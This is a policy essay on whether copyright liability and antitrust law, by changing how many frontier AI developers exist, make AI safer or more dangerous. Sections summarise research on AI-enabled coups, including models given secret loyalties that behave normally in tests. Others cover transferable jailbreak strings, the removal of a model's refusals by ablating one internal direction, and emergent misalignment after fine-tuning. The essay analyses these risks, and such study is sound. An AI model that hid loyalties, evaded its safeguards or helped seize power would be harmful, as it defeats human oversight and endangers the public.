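Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an antitrust exemption, though many would welcome official guidance. One cites a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that a group of competitors cannot defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. Developers who agreed to delay their models and defended the agreement on safety grounds would be making a very similar argument.

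Other kinds of cooperation are much less risky. Developers can probably share methods for testing models or warn each other about attacks, since neither reduces competition much. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But limits on speed matter most in the race model, and they are the hardest to defend in court.

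Mergers, which Armstrong and colleagues favoured, face a similar obstacle. If two of five equal developers merged, the HHI would rise from 2,000 to 2,800. The 2023 merger guidelines presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points.

Congress could avoid most of these problems by setting the limits itself, as Amodei now proposes. A developer that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its competitors, and the law could cover every developer that sells in the United States, including those that would never have signed an agreement. Limits would then no longer depend on having few enough developers to reach an agreement, although the government could still check compliance more easily if there were few.

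## The case that fewer frontier developers would be more dangerous

People who think fewer frontier developers would be more dangerous worry first about what a developer could do deliberately if it had no strong rivals. They also worry that a fault in a widely used model would affect everyone at once, and that outsiders would have trouble checking a handful of powerful companies. The case for having few developers is mostly about accidents caused by haste or bad judgment.

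### Seizing power without other people's help

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Anyone who wants to take over a country has so far needed thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems able to do those people's jobs could remove this obstacle. They describe three dangers:

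- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- Somebody at a developer could give its models a secret loyalty. The models would behave normally in tests, and governments and armies would buy them.
- A small group could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Having more developers helps most against exclusive access. If several have similar systems, a government or a rival company can use one to detect or resist an attack. It also limits the reach of secret loyalties, since an army that buys from four suppliers would have them in only some of its systems. Having more developers does little to stop a head of state, who needs only one compliant developer and is more likely to find one among ten than among three.

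Having more developers also means having more people who could attempt a coup. If each of *n* developers has a probability *q* of trying and *s* of succeeding if it tries, the total risk is about *nqs* when the numbers are small. Suppose *q* is 2%. A single developer with a 50% chance of success creates a risk of 1%, and so do ten developers with a 5% chance each. So the argument holds only if rivals reduce *s* by a larger factor than they increase *n*. That is plausible, because a powerful AI system is much less of an advantage when others have equally good ones, but nobody has a way to measure the size of this effect.

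Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers forbid their models to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent groups. A single developer could in principle do all of this, for example by giving a legislature and the courts the same systems as the president.

### One Western project or several

Before publishing the coup paper, the research group Forethought considered whether Western countries should combine their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), it guessed that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but said it was very uncertain.

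A single project would have more resources than any one of several competitors. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the public would have weaker AI than the project itself. And it would probably work more closely with the US government, since the president and other officials can deal with only a limited number of companies.

A government could inspect one or two developers more easily than ten, but it might not want to restrain a project it relied on for its own AI. A well-designed project could let other companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could limit its lobbying. But the project's leaders could later abandon such rules, whereas a company with competitors must keep selling good products to survive.

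Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies. It doubts the benefit would be large, because regulation could also slow the race and companies sometimes compete to look safer. China might respond by combining its own projects and trying harder to steal from the West's. A single project would leave thieves with fewer security systems to attack, but it would also be a more valuable target.

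This analysis contains no data. It also compares one project with several, whereas copyright claims are much more likely to remove a developer or two than to leave only one. The form of a single project also matters. One note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) tentatively calls a project run jointly by several governments feasible and desirable.

### Who controls the leading developers

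A small number of people already control most of the leading developers. Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 gives a single share 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by seven of Anthropic's co-founders holds that share. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

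Two arrangements limit the founders' control. If most of them can't agree, their shares are voted in the same proportions as the public's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, elects a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

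One or two people also control other developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes in Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. OpenAI is an exception, because a nonprofit foundation has appointed the directors of its business since the October 2025 reorganisation.

Founder control can help safety, since ordinary shareholders might object to an expensive delay. But it also means outsiders can do little if the founders' judgment is poor. In that situation, each developer that leaves the frontier removes one of the few groups able to challenge the others.

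### When everyone relies on the same model

In an algorithmic monoculture, many people or companies rely on the same algorithm, so one flaw can affect them all, as one disease can destroy a region's crops if every farmer plants the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens and even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

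In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose only one of three candidates is good. A firm's own staff rank the good candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either makes a mistake, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or last. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

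| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 44% if both had relied on their own staff. When the firms judge independently, the second may notice a good candidate the first overlooked, but with a shared ranking it repeats the first firm's mistake.

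*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that the damage has a limit. In a more general version of the model, firms acting in their own interest always get at least half of the best possible total value, provided that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The loss can be much larger if a source of advice can be systematically wrong, which is the kind of error safety researchers worry about. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also finds the usual objections to monoculture weaker than critics suppose. But it discusses hiring, lending and criminal justice, where an error can ruin somebody's life but can't destroy a society.

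### How independent different models are

More developers would protect against shared failure only if their models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

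When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% of the time on the larger one. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the smaller leaderboard this added only about 2 percentage points, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. More accurate models therefore tend to share more of their errors, even when different companies built them.

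Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants were unsuitable. If all the employers had used one model for the same job, 75% would have gotten none, so using a variety of models helped a great deal but did not make the decisions independent.

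Two models may also fail together because a question is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards and found that allowing for each question's difficulty greatly reduced the unexplained agreement, and sometimes reversed it. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. Questions in a blind spot shared by all the models would therefore look difficult too, so the analysis cannot distinguish a shared blind spot from a hard question. The reason matters less to somebody relying on one model to catch another's mistakes, because both miss the problem either way.

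Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this use directly. They gave 15 open-weight models true and false claims and measured how often two models accepted the same false one. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that happens at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, then by the formula this should reduce shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 4.2%. In the experiment, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose slightly with another. A more accurate second model helped more than one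 from a different family.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models gave about as much information as 2.2 independent models would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The standard formula for the number of independent votes is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of models and ρ is their average correlation, which was 0.39 here. The table shows the results for panels of other sizes.

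| Models on the panel | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 |

Going from three developers to ten would add about half a vote if the new models were as similar as the old ones. Losing one of three would subtract about a quarter of a vote. An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of questions in a mathematics test. That is more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, but it was only 17 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

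*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says models from different companies are so similar because developers train on much of the same public text, adapt or imitate the same earlier models, and measure progress with the same tests. But it also cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Diversity therefore helps, especially when there are very few models. A developer with unusual data or methods would help more than another company training on the same web pages.

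### Influence over regulators

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often lobby more effectively than large ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost AI developers $1 billion in total. With two equal developers, each would save $500 million by defeating the rule and would have good reason to pay for lobbyists. With 20, each would save $50 million and may leave the lobbying to others.

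Some evidence for this comes from outside AI. Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti found in *Political Power and Market Power* that mergers in the United States between 1999 and 2017 were followed by large and lasting increases in lobbying. But more lobbying does not always change the law, and they did not study AI developers separately.

Evidence from AI is mixed. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk under the AI Act, and that Parliament's text reflected some of OpenAI's requests. But later that year Mistral, then a few months old, also lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models, with the French government's support. A small developer can be influential if a government sees it as a national champion.

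Large developers also oppose each other. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that fights state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports AI safeguards. If only one developer remained, no rival would have both the money and the technical knowledge to contradict it.

There is little evidence for the stronger claim that frontier developers already control their regulators. That control could explain the weak terms of the White House Accord, but so could the Trump administration's general dislike of regulation, just as well. The administration also rejected the developers' request for a broad antitrust exemption, which is hard to explain if the developers control policy.

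### Dependence on a few suppliers

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, own part of the company and sell competing models. The main class of shares they hold carries no votes, so their influence comes from supplying chips and cloud services. Either could in theory raise prices or delay deliveries, but there is little sign that they have used this power against Anthropic.

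Developers have used similar power over their own customers. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding start-up. Windsurf could still offer its users models from Google and others, but it would have had no comparable alternative if Anthropic had been the only frontier developer.

Having more developers doesn't protect against disruption if they all depend on the same supplier. On November 18, 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all frontier developers also rely on chips made by one company, TSMC in Taiwan. Adding another developer that relies on the same factories would not protect against an earthquake or a blockade there.

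### Scrutiny by rivals and outside researchers

Rival developers know what faults to look for in each other's models and gain customers if they find them. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. However, both companies agreed to these tests, and each had a reason to emphasise the other's faults over its own.

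Independent researchers have no product to defend, but what they can discover depends on their access to models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used the internal calculations of open-weight models to find strings of characters that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though much less often on Claude. Researchers who could only type questions into those chatbots would have had far more trouble finding the strings.

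Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each, they found a single pattern of internal activity that largely determined whether the model refused a request. Gorbett and colleagues also needed open weights, because they read the internal activity of both models in each pair.

Other findings needed less access. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid service for customising models to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team reproduced a weaker version of the effect in open-weight models, so other researchers could study its causes without OpenAI's permission.

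Open weights help attackers too. Arditi and colleagues switched off a model's refusals by removing the pattern they had found, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do the same cheaply. This makes the unilateralist's curse a serious objection to open release, especially for the most capable models.

Researchers may not need open weights at the frontier, since many of these discoveries came from models that were small even at the time. A government could also require frontier developers to give approved researchers access to their models' internals without publishing the weights. This would be easier to arrange with three companies than with ten. But the approved researchers would depend on the government and the developers for permission, and a developer that controlled the terms could exclude its critics. Smaller models also don't always behave like larger ones, so researchers who can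 inspect only old or weak models may miss faults that first appear at the frontier.

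## Which developers liability removes, and what that does to safety

So far there is little evidence that copyright liability has changed the number of frontier developers. If it does remove some, it will tend to spare those with the most money, lawyers and data of their own. Judges deciding fair use and juries setting damages do not consider how carefully a company tests its models for danger, so the effect on safety depends on which developers leave and who gains their customers.

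### How developers compare on safety

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available by June 3, 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six areas, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. The table shows three of the areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

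| Developer | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B– | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C– | F |
| Z.ai | China | D– (0.88) | F | D– | F |
| Alibaba | China | D– (0.87) | F | D– | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D– | D | F |
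| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American-owned developers average 1.78, compared with 0.74 for the three Chinese ones. But Anthropic scores 2.01 points higher than xAI, almost twice the gap between the two national averages. A lawsuit that removed xAI would raise the American average to 2.07, while one that removed Anthropic would lower it to 1.57.

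Neither wealth nor respect for copyright predicts these safety scores well. Meta and xAI have some of the richest backers in the industry but score well below Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has the highest score even though it has paid the largest copyright settlement.

The index measures what companies publish better than what they do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell weak safety work from poor disclosure, and it could not assess how well companies protect their models' weights from theft. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, including one of the three Chinese companies. The index also reflects the institute's own priorities. One indicator gives credit for answering the survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

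A developer's safety practices can also change with its competition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some made pausing conditional on what competitors do. If copyright liability removed some developers, the rest might therefore become more careful because they had fewer rivals, or less careful because no rival's better practices would make theirs look bad.

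### If only small developers and universities leave

Most arguments for having fewer developers would not apply if liability removed only small companies and academic groups. In the race model, losing a developer far behind the leaders hardly affects safety. Governments would have just as many frontier companies to inspect. Fewer groups could release open-weight models, but this would weaken the unilateralist's curse only a little, because the models that small groups train from scratch are well behind the frontier.

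Outside research would suffer more. The research group EleutherAI released the Pile, a large collection of training text, four and a half years before its openly licensed successor, the Common Pile. Many projects used the Pile as a standard, which let researchers compare model designs without differences in training text affecting the results. But the Pile included the pirated books in Books3 and went offline under pressure from copyright owners, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*.

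Websites have also responded to AI companies' crawlers by blocking crawlers in general. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that this makes the best-maintained data less available, especially to organisations with less money. In this case liability would bring almost none of the safety benefits of a smaller field, and fewer people would be able to check the large developers' work.

### If one or two American frontier developers leave

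All the arguments about numbers apply if liability removes one of the three developers at the frontier. When every team knows everyone's capability, the race model gives a chance of disaster of

1 − (*a*/(*n* + 1)) × (1 − (1 − 1/*a*)^(*n* + 1))

where *n* is the number of teams and *a* is µ/*e*, the importance of capability divided by enmity. If µ is 2 and *e* is 0.5, *a* is 4. Going from three teams to two then lowers the risk from 32% to 23%.

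But the model assumes that every team would behave the same way in the lead. Losing the most careful of three real companies could cancel that gain. Its engineers and chips would probably go to its rivals, as most of Inflection's staff went to Microsoft. The two remaining developers would find it easier to agree on precautions, but each would have one fewer rival able to expose its faults or resist an attempt to seize power.

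Damages alone are unlikely to remove a frontier developer from the market, given how easily Anthropic raised money after its settlement. A court order could do more harm. *Position* (2026) argues that measures taken after training, such as filtering a model's output, do not remove liability for the training itself, and that one possible remedy is algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete a model because of how the company obtained the training data. A frontier developer that lost all its models could fall far behind its competitors while it trained new ones. No court has yet ordered a frontier developer to delete a model over copyright, and a judge might prefer to order payment when the infringing works are a tiny part of the training data.

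### If development moves abroad

An American developer might train its models in a country with looser copyright rules, or it might fall behind foreign developers that already work under such rules. Only falling behind would greatly change who builds frontier AI.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Don't Let Copyright Kill American AI* names Japan and Israel as allies hoping to attract AI development with friendlier rules on data mining. If OpenAI moved its training to Japan, the effect on safety would be small. The same people would run its safety tests, and although American inspectors would need Japan's cooperation to visit the data centres, Japan could join an agreement among democratic countries like the one Amodei proposes.

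A shift toward Chinese developers would matter more. American developers would have a smaller lead, and so less time to take precautions, and agreements among them would cover a smaller share of frontier development. More of the leading models would also be open-weight. But a single American company would find it harder to gain overwhelming power if Chinese companies had equally good systems.

The low Chinese grades give some reason to worry about this shift, but they partly reflect a different regulatory system. The experts received an explanation of Chinese regulation to help them judge fairly, and still concluded that the Chinese developers mostly deferred to government rules instead of planning for extreme risks themselves. None of the three had published a full safety framework. Mistral, which works under the EU's AI Act, had not published one either, so strict laws at home do not guarantee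 a high grade.

Copyright seems unlikely to cause such a shift by itself, because Chinese developers would still be short of advanced chips.

### Whether lawsuits make developers more secretive

Liability can affect safety even if no developer leaves, because it gives companies a reason not to disclose their training data, which would show copyright owners whom to sue. In February 2023 Meta published the sources used for its first Llama model, including Books3. Authors cited that disclosure when they sued Meta in July. Later that month Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix of publicly available text.

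Kandpal and colleagues think the lawsuits have drastically reduced transparency without much changing where developers get their data. They compare models from 2020 to 2022 with later ones, and report that researchers at some companies said lawsuits had kept them from publishing work on data. These accounts are the most direct evidence of an effect, although the researchers are anonymous.

Developers have reasons besides liability to keep their training data secret. When OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, a few months before authors sued it, it cited competition and safety. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), a report from a meeting of 30 specialists, describes the lawsuits as one of several factors in this secrecy.

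*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Companies changed less than the 2025 fall suggests, because that edition kept only nine questions unchanged and made several others stricter. The index also cannot be used to compare disclosure before and after the lawsuits, because its first edition appeared in October 2023, after authors had sued OpenAI and Meta. Companies scored poorly on training data in all three editions.

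In 2025 the average company earned 31% of the points for explaining how it acquired its data and 15% for describing the data's size and contents. For acquisition, IBM scored 100%, AI21 Labs 92%, Google and Meta 33% each, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8%, and Mistral and xAI 0%. Wan and colleagues accept that copyright litigation discourages disclosure but conclude that it cannot explain such large differences. The most open companies sell mainly to businesses. For IBM, which promises to defend customers against copyright claims, openness about data may even help sales.

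Lawsuits also force developers to disclose some information. The public learned about Meta's use of LibGen through court records. But disclosure through lawsuits is slow and depends on the defendant's account of its own files. In September 2026 Meta told a court that it had identified nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, in its training data. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

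Fear of lawsuits probably makes small open projects less willing to publish their data, while a large company can keep its data private and still sell its model. Liability may therefore favour secretive developers as well as rich ones.

### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

Two laws work in the opposite direction. One is the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model. The duty began in August 2025 for new models and will cover older ones from August 2027. Regulators could enforce it from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but they will not audit individual works, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

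AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) checked compliance that week. It gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C– and D for usefulness. No company named the websites it had crawled, although the official template includes that question. Many said they had used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could work out which pages they had copied. The assessment found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

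California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to describe their training data in general terms and state whether the data include copyrighted works and whether they bought or licensed the data. OpenAI and Anthropic posted descriptions, but xAI sued, claiming that the information is a trade secret. In March, a federal judge refused to block the law (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

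*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that these disclosures are too vague to help creators, and that letting creators check whether a developer used their work would be more effective. Two bills in Congress come closer to that. According to Shimel, the TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand records if they suspect in good faith that their work was used, and the CLEAR Act would create a public database of copyrighted training material.

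The law firm Jones Walker points out that mandatory disclosures could give copyright owners the evidence they have been fighting for in court. As long as honest disclosure can lead to a billion-dollar claim, companies have a strong reason to reveal as little as the law allows. In Britain, which does not require these disclosures, 63% of artists surveyed did not know whether an AI company had trained on their work, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026).

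### What researchers lose when data is hidden

Researchers need the training data to check whether a model worked out its answers or memorised them. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, but 300 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right. It then answered 500 of the other 700 correctly, which is 71%, compared with 80% on the full test. The same problem affects safety tests, because a model that has seen the questions may behave well on them and badly elsewhere. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

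Hidden data also makes safety claims hard to check. A developer may say it removed instructions for making weapons before training, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that auditors can't confirm this without seeing how the developer filtered the data, and that companies warning about such dangers had disclosed none of their filtering work. Studies of privacy and bias face similar limits, because an outsider who finds a fault in a model can't trace it to the text that caused it.

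Developers could show their training data to safety auditors in confidence. That would solve much of the problem, but an auditor's notes could become evidence in a copyright case. A law protecting those notes would give developers one less reason to refuse an audit, and copyright owners could still demand the underlying records through the courts.

### Copyright lawsuits as a brake on AI

Some people who think AI is advancing too quickly welcome the lawsuits because they might slow it down. *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed paying for artists to sue OpenAI over its image generator DALL-E 2, much as the investor Peter Thiel secretly financed a lawsuit against the website Gawker. A ruling that training needs a licence would leave developers with less data and so weaker models.

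A reply to the post *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines?* argues that the lawsuits have little effect on progress and may even speed it up slightly by pushing developers toward synthetic data. On this view, progress depends mainly on computing power and better algorithms, and a somewhat smaller dataset matters little.

The size of the payments supports the reply. A developer that paid entirely from its computing budget would lose the progress that money could have bought. The table compares four payments with the $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024, and with the average of $50 billion a year that Anthropic has committed to Google and Amazon.

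| Payment | Equivalent time at $5 billion a year | Equivalent time at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the whole market for AI content licences, $816 million | 60 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic's settlement, $1.5 billion | 110 days | 11 days |
| Minimum damages on all 10.8 million works claimed against OpenAI, $8.1 billion | 19 months | 59 days |
| The same works at Anthropic's price per book, $33 billion | 6.6 years | 8 months |

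These figures probably overstate any real delay, because investors can replace the money and Anthropic paid in instalments. They also describe only one company, while its competitors continue. The forecast was that a six-week training delay at Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. If the same ratio holds, losing 11 days would postpone them by less than a day.

A court order would slow developers more than having to pay would, particularly if it made every American developer retrain its models on licensed data. But the New York Times's case has produced no fair use ruling in three years, so people who want a pause soon can't count on the courts for one. A slowdown caused by copyright would also be poorly targeted, because it would affect a model that writes novels more than one trained by reinforcement learning to break into computers. And artists who sue for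 payment have no reason to keep suing once they are paid, even if AI remains just as dangerous.

### The national security argument

Others fear the same delay. An article in Lawfare calls the American lead over China fragile and describes copyright lawsuits as an existential threat to the leading laboratories. After Anthropic's settlement, the Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, warned that the full cost might remain unknown for a decade, as different juries and courts reach different conclusions. It said this could make the United States lose its race with China, whose developers worry less about access to data.

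OpenAI tied training on copyrighted work to national security in March 2025, when it asked the White House to protect its freedom to do such training. The Justice Department made the same connection in its filing for OpenAI, which referred to drones, intelligence analysis and battlefield targeting. Ross Intelligence also made the argument to the Third Circuit in March 2026, although it had built a legal search engine, and lost six months later. Its lawyers had said that a finding of fair use was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

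Shimel replies that competition with China is not one of the four fair use factors, and that if the country needs his company's articles to win, it can pay for them. Federal law already offers a model for such payment. When a contractor copies a protected work for the government with its authorisation, the owner can claim compensation from the government but cannot sue the contractor. Shimel also sees a double standard in Congress. One bill would have the government work to stop foreign rivals from copying the abilities of American models, while authors are still waiting for the right to find out who copied their books.

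National security is a much stronger argument against letting owners refuse the use of their work than against making developers pay for it. If courts let millions of owners withhold their work, American developers could lose data that Chinese developers keep using. A payment of $1.5 billion equals what a frontier developer spends on computing in days or weeks, so it is unlikely to decide a race between countries. Under a statutory licence, developers would pay owners but wouldn't need their permission, so the data would stay available and most of the security concern would be met.

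The argument also assumes that a longer American lead makes the world safer. That is more plausible if the leader uses some of its lead to take precautions. The Justice Department asked for broad freedom to train but did not ask developers for any safety commitment in return.
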